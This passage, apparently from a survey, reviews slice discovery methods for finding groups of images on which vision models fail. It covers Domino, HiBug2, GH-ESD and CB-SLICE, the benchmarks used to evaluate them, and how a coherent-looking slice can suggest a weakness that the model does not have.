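### Weights, sizes and numbers of slices

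Domino's γ controls the trade-off between how many errors a slice contains and how similar its inputs are. A high value produces slices with more errors, though their inputs may have less in common, while a low value produces slices whose inputs look alike but on which the model may do well. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when slices seem incoherent and raise it when they contain too few errors. PlaneSpot's w works in the same direction as γ, and MCSD's λ works in the opposite direction.

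Yu and colleagues tested several values of λ on photographs of people with blond hair, for which the classifier's overall accuracy was 76.4%. They found slices in the validation data, trained a small network to recognise similar images, and applied it to the test data. With λ at 0.8, the resulting slice had an accuracy of 18.1% and a compactness of 3.71. Raising λ to 2 increased compactness to 8.09 and accuracy to 33.8%. Raising it to 3 did not increase compactness further, but accuracy rose to 45.1%.

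When λ = 0, the algorithm takes the validation images with the highest losses, nearly all of which the classifier presumably got wrong. Yet the classifier was right on 27.8% of similar test images, a higher share than at λ = 0.8. Giving some weight to coherence apparently helped the search find errors that recur in new data.

Choosing the number of slices is another problem. If an algorithm forms too few, it puts separate faults in one group. Plumb and colleagues found that such merging explained a significant portion of the cases in which four methods missed planted weaknesses. If an algorithm forms too many, it splits one fault across several groups, and small groups can have high error rates by chance. For example, suppose a model misclassifies 20% of all images and an algorithm forms 25 groups of ten images that are unrelated to the model's errors. The chance that at least one group contains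 five or more errors is about 57%.

Slice Finder controls this kind of false discovery, but the five embedding methods include no comparable test. *GH-ESD* (2025) reintroduces statistical checks for models that locate or outline objects. It tests whether each hypothesized image pattern affects performance. For the other methods, measuring accuracy on fresh data offers some protection.

Spotlight and MCSD require the user to choose the size of a group instead of the number of groups. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlights covering from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest were too selective to show a pattern, and the largest were too broad. They settled on 2% for images, which a person can scan quickly, and 5% for other data.

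One minimum slice size may not suit every fault in a model. Plumb and colleagues compared two minimum sizes for Spotlight that performed almost identically on average but differed markedly in how well they detected broad and narrow weaknesses. They could tune their settings on models with planted weaknesses, but a developer looking for an unknown fault has no known weaknesses to tune on. Yu and colleagues offer a partial substitute for choosing λ. They find slices in half of the validation data, measure them on the other half, and keep the value of λ that gives the most compact slice, provided that accuracy on it is at least 15 percentage points below overall accuracy. They still set the slice size from experience.

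## How do researchers work out why a group fails?

A developer can act on a group of examples returned by a slice discovery method only if three claims hold: the model fails on these examples, the examples share an attribute, and the attribute causes the failures. People often conflate these claims, but each needs different evidence. Labelled data are enough to show that the model fails. To show that the shared attribute predicts failure, a developer has to collect other examples with that attribute and measure accuracy on all of them. To show that it causes the failures, a developer has to change only the attribute and see whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a copyright tag onto a picture of a car.

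Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, give a formula for when a sentence describes a failure. A sentence such as "a street in fog" qualifies if

average performance on all images the sentence fits < average performance on all images − β,

where the user chooses the margin β. A sentence that fits every failure may still not qualify. "A photo of a street" could fit all the errors of a driving system, but it would fit the successes as well. The formula doesn't mention causes. If fog usually comes with poor light, both "fog" and "poor light" may pass, even if only one of them confuses the model.

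### Features from a second network

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, describe one network's failures with features taken from another. The second network is "robust", which means that its training minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of each image x:

minimise the average, over training images, of the highest loss at any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ.

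Earlier work found that people can interpret the features of such networks more easily. The method, called Barlow, shows a person the images that activate a feature most, heatmaps of where it responds, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it. The altered copies help when the heatmaps are ambiguous. For example, one feature's heatmaps fell on the body of one monkey, the tail of another and the face of a third, but strengthening the feature exaggerated the limbs and tails.

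Barlow takes all images of one class and picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the diagnosed network was wrong. It then fits a decision tree, at most three levels deep, to predict the errors. A standard ImageNet network had an error rate of 30.9% for purses. The rate rose to 41.8% for images where a feature that responds to buckles was weak, and these images accounted for 64% of the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses.

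Users can also group images by the network's prediction. Its predictions of "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, were wrong 20.9% of the time overall, but 31.8% of the time when a dog-collar feature was weak. Singla and colleagues call a cue like the collar spurious, because it has nothing to do with the breed. They call the buckle overemphasised, because it is a real part of many purses but the network relies on it too much. A person has to distinguish the two cases, because the tree cannot.

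The team searched for errors in the training images because ImageNet has about 1,300 of them per class and only 50 validation images. Training errors are usually a poor guide, but the network misclassified nearly a third of the training images of purses, so the team at least had many errors to examine.

Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each tried Barlow on two groups of images. All could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. Some features were hard to name because they responded to two things at once, such as sky and wires. The participants also found cues that surprised them, including a hair feature that influenced seat belt recognition.

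When the features come from a different network, Singla and colleagues treat them as attributes of the data, which the diagnosed network may or may not represent. The tree shows that errors are more common when the buckle feature is weak. To show that buckles are the reason, researchers would need to test the network on images edited to add or remove them.

### Matching a group to a phrase

Domino goes straight from a group to words. Since CLIP embeds images and phrases together, the simplest approach would be to choose the phrase nearest to the slice's average image. For a slice of cars photographed at night, however, that phrase would probably be "a car". Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore subtract the average embedding of the most common class in the slice:

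score of a phrase = t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class),

where t is the phrase's embedding and z̄ denotes an average image embedding. Domino returns the phrase with the highest score.

In an embedding with only two numbers, one for "car" and one for "night", the slice might average (0.8, 0.5) and the class of cars (0.8, 0.1). Without the subtraction, "a car", at (1, 0), scores 0.8 and "at night", at (0, 1), scores 0.5. Subtracting the class average from the slice average leaves (0, 0.4), so "a car" scores 0 and "at night" scores 0.4.

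Domino can only choose from a list of phrases prepared in advance, and the list need not come from the dataset under study. It ranked the right name first for 35% to 41% of planted slices in ordinary photographs. Automatically assembled phrases can also be meaningless, such as "a photo of setup by banana", an example given in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025).

Subtracting the class average removes what is typical of the class, but what remains may have little to do with failure. If a slice of night-time cars also contains many red cars, "red" may score well even though the model handles red cars well. Csurka and colleagues instead compare each cluster of hard images with the nearest cluster of easy ones, which is likely to have similar content. One of their methods ranks sentences by how much better they match the hard cluster than the easy one. Another keeps only the high-ranking sentences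 that also match the hard cluster closely, because a sentence can fit the hard images better than the easy ones and still describe neither. The methods also work without correct labels, because they can use the model's confidence to sort images into hard and easy.

### A direction from successes to errors

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) skips the step of forming groups. For each class, it trains a linear support vector machine on CLIP embeddings of validation images to separate those the diagnosed network got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the resulting boundary, w, points from errors to successes.

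To find words for this direction, they take a general caption r, such as "a photo of a cat", and more specific captions c, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". Each specific caption gets the score

w · (c − r) ÷ ‖c − r‖,

which measures only what the extra words add. The most negative score marks the caption that points most strongly towards errors.

The team used CLIP's embeddings rather than the diagnosed network's own because a network trained mostly on old men and young women may memorise the few old women in its training set. Its embeddings of those women could then differ from its embeddings of old women outside the training set, and the errors would not line up along one direction.

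On such a face dataset, old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. In a second test, the researchers made one of the five subclasses rare during training in each of 20 broad classes. The caption for the rare subclass ranked hardest in 80% of the classes and among the two hardest in 95%. But the only candidate captions were the names of the five subclasses, and choosing among those is much easier than choosing among Domino's thousands of phrases.

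The support vector machine's accuracy on held-out images measures how consistent the errors are. The accuracy stays low if the errors share nothing that a straight boundary in CLIP's space can capture. In the face experiments, accuracy rose as the planted correlation got stronger. But the method finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a second fault or blend it with the first.

For ordinary photographs, the method identified white cats on grass and black dogs as hard. The researchers had no labels for these groups, so they measured accuracy on the test images closest to each caption in CLIP's space. Accuracy was lower for the hard captions than for the easy ones. They also used an image generator to turn the directions into pictures, and the network did worse on the hard pictures than on the easy ones. This comes closer to a causal test because the researchers chose what to vary,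 but a generated white cat on grass may differ from a generated indoor cat in many ways besides coat and setting.

The X-ray results don't establish why the network fails. For images without effusion (fluid around the lungs), the method flagged blurrier, darker pictures. Technicians had taken many of these from front to back, a position they use when a patient is too ill to stand. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the class but 55% of the network's errors and 60% of the images the method flagged. Jain and colleagues suggest that the network might rely on the position, but the same figures would fit a network that responds to the blur or to other signs of illness in patients who could not stand.

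### Naming the attributes first

Chen, Zhao and Xu call methods like Domino "slice-then-tag", because they form a group and then look for words to describe it. HiBug2 reverses the order. A language model that can read images (GPT, in the experiments) proposes attributes and their possible values, or tags, such as "standing" and "lying down" for the attribute "pose". It then tags every image. A slice is any combination of tags, so its tags already describe it, and finding the slices where a network fails is much like searching the columns of a table.

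The choice of attributes determines which faults the method can find. HiBug2 requests attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, including sharpness and lighting. It also prompts GPT to describe what distinguishes pairs of images from the dataset, which helps reveal peculiarities of the data, and to identify features that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart.

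With 20 attributes of four tags each, there are 72,960 slices that combine three attributes and more than 1.2 million that combine four. HiBug2 avoids checking most of them. It starts with single tags, discards any slice with fewer than ten images, and builds larger combinations only from the rest. This works because adding a condition to a slice can never add images. If only eight images show white bears at night, there is no need to check white bears lying down at night. For four attributes, this search was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination. Slices can't be discarded this way based on accuracy, because a model can do well on a slice and badly on part of it.

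The team tested three classifiers on five kinds of bear. They counted a slice as an error slice if a classifier's accuracy on it was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. They found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, a standard image network, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. CLIP and BLIP are both trained on images and text. Based on one slice, ResNet18 seems to confuse white teddy bears that are not holding anything with polar bears.

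A single fault can add several slices to these counts. A problem with white bears, for example, would turn up in many combinations that include "white". Some slices may also be due to chance, because they can be so small. If a model is right 78% of the time, roughly ResNet18's accuracy in the team's tests, about one in twenty random groups of ten images would have an accuracy low enough to count.

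Chen and colleagues also use the slices to study what causes failures. They compared the worst tenth of slices for each model and found an average overlap of 86% among four object detectors but only 31% among the three bear classifiers. They infer that detectors fail mainly because some scenes are hard, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. That is plausible, but models could also share failures because they were trained on similar data.

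A good explanation should also predict unobserved failures. HiBug2 takes a known error slice, replaces one tag with the most similar tag for the same attribute, and tests the model on the resulting slice. Alternatively, GPT proposes slices from a description of the task, without any information about the model. On bear images, performance was 7.6% below the overall level for slices made by replacing tags and 18.4% below for slices GPT proposed. For an object detector, the figures were 64.6% and 18.0%. GPT's success on the bear images suggests that some of its slices would be hard for most models, so they reveal little about this model's particular weaknesses.

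The method assumes that the tags are right. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags will barely change a slice's average. That is reasonable for large slices, but two wrong tags could matter in a slice of ten images. The errors will also not cancel out if GPT mistags the same images that the diagnosed model gets wrong.

### Hypotheses about parts of an image

Some conditions are hard to express as a list of tags. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded", for example, leave out what is in front of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* replaces tags with sentences such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" and tests them on individual objects. Testing individual objects matters for object detection because a model can find nine cars in a picture and miss the tenth.

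A language model writes some hypotheses from general knowledge of the task. For others, a vision-language model describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring details into sentences. The vision-language model then receives each hypothesis together with a marked region and answers yes or no. Its match score is

c = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the raw scores it gives the two words. A score of 0.9 means that it strongly favours "yes".

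GH-ESD then checks whether errors become more common as regions match a hypothesis more closely. It drops regions with match scores below 0.5, sorts the rest, and fits a line to errors against match scores within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line rises by more than 0.2. It kept the hypotheses about dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that will not close. It rejected the one about very distant cars because their errors followed no consistent trend, and it had too few examples to judge the one about cars largely hidden by trees.

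A rising trend is better evidence than a single average because a badly chosen group is less likely to produce a rising trend. However, taking the steepest of many short windows makes it more likely that a steep trend will appear by chance. An alternative version, which uses rank correlation with a significance test, performed about equally well, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77. Its results held up after a correction for multiple testing. Both versions provide only correlational evidence because neither changes the images.

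To evaluate the method, three computer-vision researchers defined 21 kinds of failure for object detection and 21 for segmentation, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions. Methods were scored by precision-at-10, the share of the ten top-ranked examples that belong to the known group. On the detection failures, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 scored 0.63. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, and those from the data alone scored 0.21. The two kinds of hypotheses overlapped little, and combining them worked best.

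GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, of which 74% were relevant to a known failure, and together they covered 90% of the known failures. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, of which 36% were relevant, and together they covered 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, judged relevance. It had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgements may have favoured them. The benchmark is also cleaner than real data, because the researchers replaced the detectors' outputs with correct answers outside the defined groups, which left no other errors to mislead a search.

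### The trouble with an outside model

All of these descriptions depend on a robust network, CLIP or a large language model rather than on the model being diagnosed. *CB-SLICE* argues that such descriptions are disconnected from how the diagnosed model reaches its answers. For example, CLIP may represent a group of images as "white cat on grass", while the failing classifier responds to a texture that CLIP does not capture.

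Outside models can also introduce their own biases. CB-SLICE describes a group of photographs of women that a classifier labelled as men. For this group, Domino's matching procedure produced the keyword "man", and a method that extracts keywords from automatic captions produced "native". A developer learns little about the classifier from either keyword. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed Domino, warn that CLIP may make failures on some groups of people harder to find because it learned from the web.

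The objection does little to weaken the claim that a model fails on a described group. If accuracy on white cats on grass is low, it is low regardless of where the phrase came from. The objection does apply to the further claim that the whiteness or the grass causes the errors.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) also use CLIP, but to interpret the diagnosed network's own embeddings. If z is the network's embedding of an image, they fit a matrix M and a vector d so that Mz + d is as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. They can then compare the mapped embedding with CLIP's embeddings of words. For a truck, it should be closer to "metallic" than to "ears".

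The same map helps to show whether a fault lies in the network's encoder, which produces the embedding, or its head, which turns the embedding into a class. The researchers take an image that the network misclassifies but CLIP gets right, translate the network's embedding and let CLIP classify the result. If CLIP now gets it wrong, the encoder has probably lost or distorted something. If CLIP still gets it right, the embedding contained the necessary information and the fault is in the head. In a network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles, about 40% of misclassifications were encoder errors and 60% were head errors. These results depend on the map's accuracy, because a poor translation would look like an encoder error. The user must also supply a suitable list of concepts.

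### Models that predict concepts first

CB-SLICE avoids the translation by diagnosing models that already work with named concepts. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, takes an image and predicts the probability that each concept, such as "black bill" or "lake", is present. The second, f, predicts the class from these concept predictions alone. Researchers can train g before f (sequential training) or train both together (joint training). In the CB-SLICE experiments, f receives a yes or no for each concept instead of a probability, which makes it harder for the model to pass other information through the bottleneck.

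This design lets a researcher switch one concept from "present" to "absent", leave the others unchanged and see whether the predicted class changes, which is impossible with an ordinary network. CB-SLICE uses such interventions both to identify which concepts matter for errors and to explain the groups it finds.

The first use gives each concept i an intervention score on each misclassified image:

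Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ).

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept and ŷ is the original distribution over classes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. CB-SLICE averages each concept's score over the errors of each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

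Suppose a model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.6, so f treats it as present, and gives the class "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. Setting "medium size" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 0.3. The divergence between these two outputs is 1.03, and setting the concept to present changes nothing, so the score is 0.4 × 1.03 ≈ 0.41. If the probability of "medium size" had been 0.99, the score would have been only 0.01. The formula therefore gives higher scores to concepts that affect the class and have uncertain predictions, and it can give a low score to a concept that the model predicts wrongly with high confidence.

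The second step groups the misclassified images. CB-SLICE converts each remaining concept probability to a logit, ln(ĉ ÷ (1 − ĉ)), and fits a Gaussian mixture to the results. Logits preserve differences in confidence that probabilities hide: 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The fit minimises

L = L_mixture + λ(L_true + L_predicted).

The first term is small when the mixture fits the logits well. The other two are small when an image's slice membership is enough to recover its true concepts and its predicted concepts. Together they pull images with the same concept mistakes into the same slice, much as Domino does with class labels and predictions.

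The third step finds keywords for each slice S with a slice-assignment score:

Aᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(P(S) with i absent ‖ P(S)) + ĉᵢ × D(P(S) with i present ‖ P(S)).

P(S) is the probability that the image belongs to the slice. The concepts with the highest average scores become the keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or incorrectly predicted. The score measures what the images in the slice have in common, not what caused the wrong prediction. The link to the class comes from the earlier filtering, which kept only concepts that can change the model's prediction.

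Marking the keywords as right or wrong distinguishes faults in f from faults in g. In one test, a model added two handwritten digits, and 90% of the training pairs showing two ones were red. On pairs of ones that were not red, the model recognised both digits but still gave the wrong sum, so the fault lay in f, which had been trained on few such pairs. In another slice, g misread a 3 on the right as a 2. More examples of the rare combination might fix the fault in f, while the fault in g calls for more varied 3s.

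### Water, land and the size of a bird

Waterbirds is a standard test set made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so models tend to fail on the exceptions. The CB-SLICE experiments used 112 concepts describing the birds and four describing the backgrounds. The table gives results for the two ways of training a bottleneck model. "Whole slice" is the share of all images in a slice that belong to the known group the slice matches.

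| Method | Precision-at-10, sequential | Precision-at-10, joint | Whole slice, sequential | Whole slice, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

CB-SLICE is clearly more precise than Domino with joint training, but only slightly more precise with sequential training, where CB-SLICE's results varied by about 0.07 between runs. The gap is larger over whole slices, partly because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, whereas Domino's slices also contain correct answers. There were also few errors, an estimated 30 landbirds on water and 16 waterbirds on land for the jointly trained model. *GH-ESD* reports a precision of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds in a different set-up, so the ranking may not hold for other models.

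CB-SLICE linked some errors on Waterbirds to the bird's size, although researchers usually attribute errors on this dataset to the background. The bottleneck models correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water, so a watery background was not enough to cause a failure. In one slice of landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds, the main keyword was "medium size", a concept the model had predicted wrongly. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% among those by a lake. A landbird mistaken for a medium-sized one in front of a lake therefore matches a combination that f has learned to associate with waterbirds. For another slice of misclassified landbirds, the comparison methods highlighted the background, with keywords such as "beach" and "ocean".

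Since f receives only concepts, a wrong size can change its prediction, which is stronger evidence than a phrase from CLIP. The next test would be to correct the size for every bird in the slice and count how many the model then classifies correctly. This would not explain why g predicted the wrong size. Since g receives the whole picture, the water may have led it to predict a medium-sized bird. The background would then still be the root of the problem, acting through the size prediction as well as directly.

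CB-SLICE also needs concept labels that are accurate and complete enough to describe the failures. If nobody had listed size as a concept, it could not have become a keyword. Using an automatic tool to produce the labels makes the method depend on an outside model again. For a set of cat and dog photographs, the researchers used CLIP to label the concepts in each image, so the bottleneck model could have learned CLIP's mistakes.

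Most deployed networks have no concept bottleneck. Developers can train a bottleneck model for the purpose or add a bottleneck on top of an existing network, but the result may behave differently from the original, so they would have to check any explanation of its errors against the network they use. An ordinary network classified 75.0% of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with 47.7% for the sequential bottleneck model and 63.6% for the joint one.

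## Do the discovered groups hold up when tested?

Most scores for slice discovery measure how well a method recovers a group the researchers already knew. A developer with a new model has no list of known groups and needs to judge whether the groups an algorithm returns are real weaknesses. Later studies have therefore built models whose weaknesses are all known, or asked people to describe the discovered groups and checked those descriptions against more data.

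### Recovering a known slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model, and labels marking a slice on which the model does worse. The data are photographs, chest X-rays and 12-second recordings of brain activity. The team created weak slices by making a subclass rare (1% to 10% of its class), making a feature correlate with the label, or mislabeling up to 30% of a subclass.

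A trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and the benchmark would not credit an algorithm for finding them. It therefore also includes simulated models, which perform worse on the known slice and make random errors elsewhere, so they probably have no other systematic weakness.

The score is precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the known slice. When a method returns several slices, the benchmark counts only the best match.

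In 2022, Domino identified 36% of the known slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. It still missed nearly two-thirds of them, even though each test setting was built to contain one. On photographs, it ranked the correct phrase first for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on how they were planted, and in its top ten for about half.

The comparison also included a baseline that only groups examples by their true label and the model's prediction, as a confusion matrix does. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's clustering had an average precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next best method. On correlation slices, the baseline beat it, probably because a spurious correlation already sorts the errors by type. For example, if a necktie detector relies on eyeglasses, most of its false alarms will be people wearing glasses, so a list of its false alarms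 is almost the same as the slice. A good score on correlation slices is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found something a developer would have missed.

Precision-at-10 also ignores members ranked below tenth, so a slice can score well even if most of its members lie outside the known group. Only the best match counts, so returning useless slices alongside a good one doesn't lower a method's score, even though a developer would have to read them all.

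### Models whose weaknesses are all known

Known slices may not be typical of unknown ones. Researchers can plant only weaknesses that a dataset's labels describe, and those labels record what somebody already thought worth noting. Plumb and colleagues add that earlier benchmarks mostly planted one weakness per model. Without a complete list of a model's weaknesses, nobody can tell whether an unexpected slice is a false alarm or a discovery. Chen and colleagues doubt that such a list could exist for real data, since people may define the attributes of the same images very differently.

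SpotCheck, the benchmark that Plumb and colleagues built, avoids the problem by using artificial images of simple shapes. The network has to detect whether an image contains a square. Six to eight features vary between images, such as the colour of a circle or the texture of a rectangle. A weakness is a combination of five to seven of these features, and the team planted up to three in each network by mislabelling every training image that fitted one of these combinations. They confirmed that the networks were right on about 99% of images outside the planted groups and on almost none inside them.

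With a complete list, the team could count both misses and false alarms. A returned group "belongs" to a weakness if at least 80% of its images fall within that weakness. A weakness counts as found if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. For example, "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" together cover "zebras". The two scores are

discovery rate = weaknesses found ÷ all true weaknesses,

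false discovery rate = returned groups that belong to no true weakness ÷ all returned groups.

The team repeated the experiment on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, by mislabelling groups such as photographs of elephants with people. They lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task is harder. They could not compute a false discovery rate, since a network trained on photographs may have weaknesses beyond those caused by the mislabelling.

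| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | False discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Every method did much worse on photographs than on drawings of shapes, even though the thresholds for photographs were easier. Spotlight was well ahead of Domino on the drawings but well behind it on photographs, partly because Domino's CLIP embedding suits photographs better. PlaneSpot came first on both kinds of image, though the same team designed PlaneSpot and the test.

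When a network had more weaknesses, the methods found a smaller share of them and made more false discoveries. Benchmarks with one planted fault therefore probably make slice discovery look easier than it is. Every method except Spotlight also had more trouble finding narrowly defined weaknesses, and all four had trouble with weaknesses that depended on the square's position in the image.

### Failures that nobody planted

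A dataset with detailed labels makes it possible to check slices against natural failures. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran a public image classifier on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, where the correct label was always "person". The classifier was right 94.4% of the time. To find the worst groups, the team searched the dataset's own attribute labels with SliceLine, which, like Slice Finder, tries combinations of attributes. The worst group was 2,947 images of women wearing hats. The classifier got 69% of them wrong, and it often labelled pictures of people in hats "artifact".

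The team then looked at the top slice from each of three discovery methods. Domino's contained 11,726 images with an error rate of 62%, and Spotlight's contained 4,050 with an error rate of 92%. Neither slice closely matched the group of women in hats, though both methods succeeded if judged by error rate alone. The overlap with that group (images in both sets divided by images in either) was only 0.13 for Domino and 0.32 for Spotlight. Given the sizes of the sets, each slice must have contained about 1,700 of the women in hats, or roughly 14% of Domino's slice and 42% of Spotlight's, so a person looking through either would have seen mostly other images.

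Domino's top slice also held 64% of all the classifier's errors, and Gannamaneni and colleagues doubt that a single concept could explain so many of them. They found Domino's descriptions too generic to be useful. The third method looks for a direction from successes to errors. Its output did mention hats, but the error rate in its slice was only 43%.

The researchers were proposing a rival method, and they could define their reference groups only by attributes that the dataset records. A low overlap might therefore mean that a slice captures a weakness the labels don't cover. But when the researchers inspected the top slices themselves, they found it hard to say what set any of them apart.

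### What people conclude from a slice

Slice discovery is meant to help people say where a model fails, and Johnson and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained a standard network on COCO without deliberately introducing faults and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted an error when the network missed an object that was in the image. For each kind of object, they took the top four slices from each of two methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, which both cluster images using the model's errors. As a baseline, they added four random samples of missed images per object, for a total of 60 slices.

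The participants were 15 computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at the top 20 images, with the errors marked, and described a group on which they thought the model did badly. They also selected the images that fitted their description and rated how hard the slice was to describe. The study collected 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

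To check a hypothesis, the researchers used the performance gap. Let D be all images of an object, and Φ the images in D that match the description. For a model f,

Gap(f, Φ) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[f(x) = y] over D − (1/|Φ|) × Σ 1[f(x) = y] over Φ,

where 1[f(x) = y] is 1 if the model is right about image x and 0 if it is wrong. The gap is the model's accuracy on the object in general minus its accuracy on the described group. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points.

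Finding every matching image for 180 descriptions would have taken too long, so the researchers worked with samples. For each description, CLIP ranked the images of the object by how well they fit, and the researchers checked the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the descriptions and left out the rest.

This procedure has its own bias, because CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first. The network found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. The researchers therefore compared each group with CLIP-selected images of the object rather than with all images of it.

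| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Average number of matching images, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001), though the three ranked in the same order at every threshold the researchers tried. Domino's nonsignificant lead over PlaneSpot contrasts with the planted-weakness tests, in which PlaneSpot found more of the weaknesses. A method's rank on those tests may therefore be a poor predictor of what people learn from it.

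Participants found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but that did not make their descriptions more reliable. The rank correlation between the number of images that matched a hypothesis and the size of its performance gap was 0.08 (p = 0.47). Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about the two algorithms' slices. Earlier papers had often treated a slice whose images share an obvious theme as evidence that the method worked.

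People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one that everybody described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Two auditors who ran the same algorithm on the same model could therefore report different faults.

The study was small and used everyday photographs. Radiologists looking at groups of X-rays might do better than students looking at photos of skis, because radiologists know what can differ between X-rays. The 44 excluded hypotheses also matter, because a description with few matching images usually refers to a rare group, and models often fail on rare groups.

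### Why a coherent slice can mislead

A slice can look coherent and still point to a weakness that does not exist. Suppose a dataset contains 200 images of trains in snow, and a model finds the train in 180 of them. That is 90%, the same as its accuracy on trains in general. An algorithm that searches for errors then returns 20 of the snowy images, including 15 that the model got wrong.

| Images | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
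|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy trains in the slice | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| Other snowy trains | 180 | 5 | 97% |
| All snowy trains | 200 | 20 | 90% |

The model has no performance gap on snowy trains overall (0.90 − 0.90 = 0), but it is right on only a quarter of the images in the slice, all of which show snow. A developer looking at the slice would see an apparent gap of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 and naturally conclude that the model fails in snow. If the company then paid for more photographs of trains in winter, it would be trying to correct a fault that the model does not have.

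The algorithm has found similar images with many errors, as it was designed to do. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this selection explains why coherence did not predict correctness in their study. Plumb and colleagues had already described the same problem. A model might be 90% accurate on zebras with people, and an algorithm could return just the 10% that the model gets wrong. SpotCheck cannot measure this effect because its networks fail on almost every image in a planted group, so they really are weak on the whole group, whichever images an algorithm picks.

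Hiding the correct answers from the algorithm can weaken the effect. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) removes the labels from Domino's clustering and keeps only the embeddings and the model's predictions, so the algorithm cannot tell which predictions are wrong. The paper forms the groups on validation data and measures performance on separate test data.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered groups, but only from 0.80 to 0.94 across the groups a standard audit would compare, which are defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray.

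The group with the lowest accuracy does not show which kind of patient the model gets wrong. The model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in this group but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients, so it called nearly every image positive. About 61% of these patients did have an enlarged heart, so the accuracy was 0.61, and about four in ten of the positive predictions were false alarms. When the team compared the group with the hospital records, its defining feature was the model's own positive predictions. An algorithm that clusters by prediction is likely to produce such a group.

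Other groups were closer to a diagnosis. One, with an accuracy of 0.77, consisted largely of women with support devices such as tubes or lines, although positive predictions were typical of this group too. The records only partly explained many of the rest, and the team used the word "unknown" in describing seven of the 15 groups. Two groups had the same description, "support devices, unknown", but the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues suggest having specialists examine such pairs to find what the records leave out.

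### Judging the complete group

A more direct remedy is to treat a slice as a source of hypotheses. The developer describes the suspected weakness in words, collects every example that fits the description, including those the model got right, and then measures accuracy on all of them. In the invented example, this means finding all 200 snowy trains.

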